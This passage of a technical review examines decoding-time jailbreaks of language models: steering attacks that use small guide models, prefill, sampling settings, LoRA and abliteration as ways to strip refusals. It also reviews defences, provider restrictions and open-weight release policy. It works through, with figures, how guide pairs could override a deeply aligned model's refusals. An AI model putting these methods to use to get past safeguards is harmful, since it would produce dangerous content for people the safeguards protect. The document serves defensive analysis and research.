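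Here $g_s$ and $g_r$ are the gradients for safety and for reasoning. If their product is positive, the two don't conflict and the update stays as it is. For a seven-billion-parameter model, leaving out this step lowered the score on competition mathematics from 93.1% to 90.6%. With it, the average on general tests fell from 65.5% to 64.8%, while the average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%.

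Refusals of harmless questions rose much more, from an average of 4.7% to 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3%. The jailbreaks in the main safety results all work through the prompt, so those results are weak evidence about attacks that use guide models.

### Training refusal into every position

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) trains for refusal at every token of an answer. It first computes a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding this direction at every position produces a teacher, a copy of the model that refuses everything, including harmless requests. The method then picks the 50 tokens that the teacher favours most consistently compared with the original model.

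The student model writes eight answers to each of 100 harmful requests. At every token, training reduces

$$\sum_{v\in S} P_{\text{student}}(v)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{student}}(v)}{P_{\text{teacher}}(v)}$$

where $S$ is the set of 50 tokens. This is the KL divergence with most of its terms left out. Restricting it to refusal tokens leaves the rest of the vocabulary largely alone, which keeps the cost to general ability low. For Qwen2.5 7B, the average rate of harmful answers on seven test sets fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, and general scores were about the same. Llama 3 8B barely improved, from 3.8% to 3.5%.

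Although the loss covers every position, the student is trained only on answers it generates itself. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B answered harmfully 1.8% of the time on the dataset that supplied the training requests. At that rate, only about 14 of the 800 answers would be harmful, so the student would get little training in recovering from harmful text. Qi and colleagues identified the same sampling problem in reinforcement learning and avoided it by writing the harmful openings into the data. The reported gains were measured on ordinary harmful and red-team requests with normal decoding. A defence that works through 50 tokens may also be easy to suppress, since an attacker would have only a short list of tokens to block.

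### What deeper alignment should do against guide models

Gradient ascent is the only defence above with a reported result against guide models, so the effect of deeper alignment must be inferred from the arithmetic of the attack. Zhao and colleagues call their method "an automated variant of the prefilling attack", meaning that the small models write the harmful opening that an attacker would otherwise supply by hand. Recovery training cut the success of supplied openings to below 5%, so it would stop the guides if they only wrote the opening. But they keep running after it, so the outcome depends on how much they still differ from each other.

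The steering formula multiplies the target's odds at each token by the guides' relative odds. The choice is between complying and refusing at the first token, and between continuing and turning back partway through a harmful answer. Suppose α is 1 and a target with deep alignment has a 90% probability of turning back at every token partway through such an answer. The table shows how different pairs of guides would affect this target.

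| Guides | Factor by which they raise the odds of carrying on | Chance of carrying on at one token | Chance of carrying on for ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% | almost none |
| Shallow pair, nearly in agreement | 2 | 18% | less than one in a million |
| Pair with a moderate late difference | 8 | 47% | 0.05% |
| Deeply aligned safe guide, unsafe guide | about 1,800 | 99.5% | 95% |

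A shallow pair of guides favours the defender. The attack works at the start of the answer but then fails, because the guides' influence fades and the target model's own tendency to refuse takes over.

The attacker could raise α, but the increase needed would be unrealistic. A model pair that only doubles the odds would need an α of nearly 10 to have a 99% chance of continuing at each token, compared with the 1.5 used in the main experiments. An α that high would probably turn the output into nonsense.

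The last row is the case that favours the attacker. Here the safe guide is also deeply aligned and, like the target, gives turning back a probability of 90%, while the unsafe guide gives it 0.5%. Dividing the unsafe guide's probability by the safe guide's cancels the target's late refusals as well as its early ones, because the two guides still differ late in the response.

A suitable safe guide may be easy to get. A developer that deepens the alignment of a whole model family will probably release the small versions too. Otherwise, the attacker could give a small model recovery training, which took Qi and colleagues only 256 harmful examples. The attacker would also need an unsafe version, which harmful fine-tuning could probably produce, since the recovery-trained model was still vulnerable to it. Deeper alignment might then only change which guides the attacker needs.

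The attack may work less well than the last row suggests, for two reasons. First, the guides have to switch to refusing at the same places and with the same words as the target. If a large target model starts its refusal with "However" and the small guide with "I cannot", the guides raise or lower the wrong tokens. Second, the token-by-token approximation should be less accurate when the guides differ throughout the answer.

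The closest experiment is LogitsTrap. Recovery training helped against it without solving the problem, but LogitsTrap uses a fixed word list, which is a cruder tool than an unsafe guide. A direct test of the argument would attack a recovery-trained 13B model with two pairs of 7B guides, where the safe guide has ordinary alignment in one pair and recovery training in the other. Strategic Deflection needs the same test. The pair with ordinary alignment should not disrupt a harmless continuation, but using a small deflecting model as the safe guide might cancel the deflection.

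Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful span inside a refusal can redirect a model, even after deeper training. So a guide that regained influence at just one later point might be enough to restart the harmful answer.

### Defences that need control of decoding

Apart from the constrained fine-tuning loss, the defences described so far are built into the model's weights, so they stay in place when someone downloads the model. Other defences work during generation and protect a model only when the defender controls its decoding.

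One is SafeDecoding, a 2024 method that, as Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, describe it, re-weights token probabilities toward safe continuations. The weak-to-strong formula does this if the two guides change places:

$$\tilde P \;\propto\; P_{\text{target}}\left(\frac{P_{\text{safe}}}{P_{\text{unsafe}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose a jailbreak prompt leaves a target with a 35% chance of refusing, a 60% chance of complying and a 5% chance of something else. With the guide probabilities from the earlier worked example and α = 1, the chance of refusing rises to about 99%. But the safe guide receives the same jailbreak prompt, and if the prompt works on it too, the ratio moves towards 1 and the protection weakens. Someone running downloaded weights can also leave the correction out or reverse it.

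Park and colleagues tested a rule that stops generation early. At each token, the rule averages the scores of the ten highest-scoring tokens from a list of agreeing words and phrases, then subtracts the same average for a list of refusing ones. A negative difference means that refusal dominates, and in most failed jailbreaks the difference turns negative early. If it hasn't turned negative within five tokens, the rule halts generation and substitutes a standard refusal.

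The tests covered four models of seven to nine billion parameters and three jailbreaks, with 60 harmful requests for each combination of model and jailbreak. The overall success rate fell from 39.6% to 13.1%, but the size of the reduction depended heavily on the attack. The table gives averages over the four models, calculated from the paper's results.

| Attack | Without the rule | With the rule |
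|---|---|---|
| Request wrapped in nested fiction | 57.9% | 3.3% |
| Searched string in the prompt | 43.8% | 18.8% |
| Request built up over several turns | 17.1% | 17.1% |

The rule did nothing against the multi-turn attack on any model. It also failed on the searched strings against Mistral, where the rate fell only from 56.7% to 53.3%.

The early signal supports the claim that the first few tokens usually determine an answer's direction, but it is too weak to be a reliable detector. The time at which refusal first dominates separates successful from failed jailbreaks with a score of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple check for refusal keywords scored 0.75. For searched strings against Qwen, the timing score was 0.52, yet the rule cut that attack's success rate from 76.7% to 8.3%. Because the signal barely separated successes from failures there, the rule must have stopped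 nearly all answers, which is harmless for harmful requests but a problem for others.

The tests on harmless requests support the same conclusion. The rule never halted a plain harmless question, but it halted 46.0% of harmless questions written in the format of a jailbreak. A variant that also requires a warning sign before the first token reduced this to 12.6%. There is no reason for a harmless answer to move towards refusal, which would explain why plain questions caused no false alarms. But the score can fall below zero for reasons unrelated to safety. On harmless questions with a string found by search attached, its average was negative for three of the four models.

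The rule requires the scores of all the listed words at every token. Park and colleagues found that the scores of the 20 most likely tokens, which are all that some interfaces return, are not enough. They also exclude attackers who manipulate the scores, as those using guide models do.

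## Which real systems are exposed

Who controls a model's decoding depends on how its developer makes it available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists options ranging from models that outsiders can't use at all to models whose weights, data and code anyone can download. Many commercial models fall between these extremes. They run on the provider's computers, and customers' software sends them requests through an application programming interface (API).

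| Access | What the user controls | Decoding attacks open to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Chat application | The prompt | Asking the same question again |
| API | The prompt and any settings the provider offers | Those that the settings allow |
| API with fine-tuning | The same, plus training examples | The same, though the user can also try to retrain the model |
| Downloadable weights | Everything | All of them |

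### Open-weight models and cheaper ways to remove refusals

Someone who has downloaded a model can run any decoding attack on it, but they can also change its weights to remove its refusals permanently. A decoding attack is only worth the trouble if it offers something that changing the weights doesn't.

One cheap way to remove a model's safety training is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a fine-tuning method that freezes the model's own weights and trains a small set of extra ones. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes matching access to a model to its risks, cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to undo the safety training of the 70B Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 of computing. Zhao and colleagues attacked the same model, and argued for steering on the grounds that fine-tuning a model of that size is "resource-intensive".

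The cost of steering grows with use, while LoRA is a one-off cost. Two 7B guides add about 20% to the computation of a 70B target, so steering costs as much as LoRA, $200, once the attacker has spent $1,000 on running the target. Below that level steering is cheaper, ignoring the cost of training the unsafe guide, and above it LoRA is cheaper. Neither cost would stop someone who can already pay to run a 70B model.

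Another way is to edit the weights directly so that the model can no longer represent the internal "refusal direction" that some defences try to strengthen. Such models are often called "abliterated". The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* reports that thousands of abliterated or "uncensored" versions of advanced open-weight models are available on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

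These ready-made versions probably matter more than the cost of making one. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort potential attackers into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. They point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can download without any special skill.

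Zhou and colleagues warn that their attack is also easy to distribute, because it needs no training. However, each user would have to run two models together with special decoding software, or three for a weak-to-strong attack, while an abliterated model is a single download that runs in ordinary software. Attackers might still prefer steering if it gave better answers. Zhao and colleagues' harm scores were mostly higher for steering than for retraining, though amplification probably explains much of the difference.

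### Targets that are costly to retrain

Steering makes most sense against a model that the attacker can run but can't afford to retrain. Zhao and colleagues had models of around 405 billion parameters in mind, but tested none above 70 billion. Open models have since grown larger, and the Chinese company Z.AI has released one with a trillion parameters.

A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so loading it requires at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Conventional fine-tuning usually needs several times more memory, because it also stores a gradient and running averages for every weight. Steering looks attractive by comparison because it only needs the model's output probabilities.

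LoRA weakens the argument, though, because it stores those extra numbers only for the small set of added weights. It still runs backward passes through the whole model, but it makes the gap between running a model and retraining it much smaller. The size of that gap is hard to estimate for the largest models of 2026, since there seems to be no published figure comparable to the $200 for Llama 2. Tse and colleagues say that both serving and fine-tuning such models take substantial computing power and expertise, and conclude that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Any of them who can run a trillion-parameter model can probably pay for LoRA as well. The attacker most likely to need steering is therefore someone who has the hardware but lacks the engineering skill to train a model spread over many processors.

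Steering a very large model presents three difficulties. The guides must share the target's vocabulary, so the attack is most practical when the developer has also released small models from the same family. The guides may also add more computation than their size suggests. Two 7B guides have 1.4% as many parameters as a trillion-parameter target, but many very large models use only part of their parameters for each token. If the target used 40 billion of them, the guides would add 35% to the computation. Most importantly, the attack may fail. Against gpt-oss-120b, the largest target in the weak-to-strong tests described earlier, the original method succeeded less than 30% of the time.

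### What commercial interfaces allow

Users of a hosted model have only the controls the provider offers. The ones that matter most for decoding attacks are sampling settings, prefill (the option to write the beginning of the model's answer), and access to token probabilities.

Anthropic has restricted prefill and sampling settings on its newer Claude models. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* recommended prefill for skipping preambles and enforcing output formats, although it didn't work with extended thinking, in which the model reasons before answering. By October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warned that using prefill or setting temperature, top-p or top-k can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. On Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, any non-default value for those three sampling settings returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* documentation.

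Older models on the same service can be less restricted. According to a November 2026 note, text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might lack Anthropic's watermark if the request used non-default sampling settings, which implies that this model still accepts them.

The notices about prefill and sampling give no reason for the restrictions. Anthropic does explain a related change, which stops many API customers from editing the earlier part of a conversation that contains the model's reasoning. *Preserved thinking* says the change is meant to prevent illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output without permission. According to Anthropic, users could edit a conversation to make Claude print reasoning that the company encrypts. Jailbreaking isn't the stated concern, and the explanation doesn't cover prefill.

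Removing prefill blocks attacks that supply the opening of an answer, and fixing the sampling settings blocks attacks that search for settings that make the model comply. A user can still send the same request many times, but a provider can monitor requests and close accounts.

Other providers still seem to offer prefill. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, a help page for software that connects to many providers' models, lists DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic as supporting it. The page is only a rough guide, because it is undated and its entry for Anthropic is wrong for the newer Claude models. DeepSeek and Mistral have also published the weights of some of their models. Restricting prefill on the hosted service would do little for those models, because users can download them and write the opening of an answer themselves.

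Access to token probabilities has varied, so the limits researchers faced when steering GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 don't show what a particular service returns today. Recent studies, including *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), report decoding-style attacks with partial or no access to probabilities, so withholding them may not be a complete defence.

Users may not need a decoding attack if a provider offers fine-tuning. *MAIAM* cites work by Zhan and colleagues, who removed the safety training of a closed model through its fine-tuning API. Anyone who stole a closed model's weights would have full control of decoding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public cases of such theft as of December 2025.

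### Evidence of misuse

The evidence that decoding attacks work comes from researchers' tests on benchmark questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how malicious users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by fine-tuning it for harmful purposes, deleting safety code or undoing the safety training, but none of these is a decoding attack. Neither the report's chapter on open-weight models nor the framework by Tse and colleagues describes a real case of misuse that involved a decoding attack.

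The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that nobody has misused these attacks. Tse and colleagues point out that developers can't see how people use a model after downloading it, so they can't detect abuse or trace it to a source. Investigators also couldn't tell from a harmful text whether it came from a steered model or an abliterated one. The better reason to doubt that decoding attacks are common is that ready-made models without refusals are much easier to use.

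### What developers test before releasing weights

Once a model's weights are public, filters that check prompts and answers offer little protection, because users can switch them off. The model still has its safety training, but users can undo that too. Some developers therefore also ask how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since 2019, in August 2025. Before the release, it deliberately fine-tuned versions for biological and cyber misuse and compared them with other open and closed models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI reported that these versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. OpenAI was testing its own models, and the result applies only to models of similar ability.

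A test like this also helps assess the risk from decoding attacks, even if it doesn't include one. Steering gets past a model's refusals but relies on the knowledge the model already has, so if a version trained specifically for misuse isn't dangerous, a version steered by two small guides probably isn't either. A test that only measures how often the released model refuses harmful requests can miss the risk entirely.

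Tse and colleagues recommend treating worst-case tests as necessary before an open release. They want the tests to cover fine-tuning, steering, model editing and other kinds of tampering, and they advise developers to set lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones. Current practice falls well short of this. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed several standards for evaluating open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all of the first four standards, and most met none.

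Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3, citing the risk of misuse. It then widened access and added an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staged release gives defenders time to prepare, but publishing the weights is still irreversible.

A longer-lasting safeguard is to remove dangerous material from the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that this resists harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. It should also help against decoding attacks, since getting past a refusal is of little use if the model lacks the dangerous information. The effect on useful capabilities is less clear. Tse and colleagues report no loss on unrelated tasks, whereas the international report warns that filtering may reduce beneficial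 capabilities. Both could be true if the losses fall on legitimate work close to the filtered subject. Filtering also doesn't stop a user from giving the model dangerous documents to work with.

### Whether to release base and aligned models together

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a developer who publishes both a base model and its aligned version also publishes everything needed for their attack. They dispute the claim by the developers of Llama 2 that open release, when done safely, "will be a net benefit to society", and call for critically reconsidering open access even to models that have had safety training.

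Releasing only one of the two models would stop the simplest form of this attack, but it would not make the released model much safer. The base model never learned to refuse. If only the aligned model were released, users could still retrain it, remove its refusals, or replace the missing base model with one from another family that shares its vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues' results are a better argument against releasing weights at all than against releasing the two models together.

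Such a policy would give up large benefits. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI". Outsiders can test them for flaws, and their availability makes the market less concentrated. Hospitals and other organisations with sensitive data can run them on their own computers, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt them. They also help safety research, as Qi and colleagues could compare aligned models with their base versions only because Meta and Google had published both.

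Companies divide over open models partly along commercial lines. *MAIAM* describes Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed frontier models, and NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face as favouring open ones, though OpenAI has also released an open model, gpt-oss. Z.AI releases open models, so it has a stake in how the framework weighs openness against risk, though Tse and colleagues write that they offer no definitive answers.

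Official bodies have mostly not called for a ban on open weights. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting them, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor open models and act if their capabilities grew. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best closed models are now less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. It discusses judging each release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies make possible.

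By that standard, decoding attacks add little to the risk of releasing a model whose refusals people can already remove cheaply. But the report also warns that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large increase, even if each release looks acceptable by itself.
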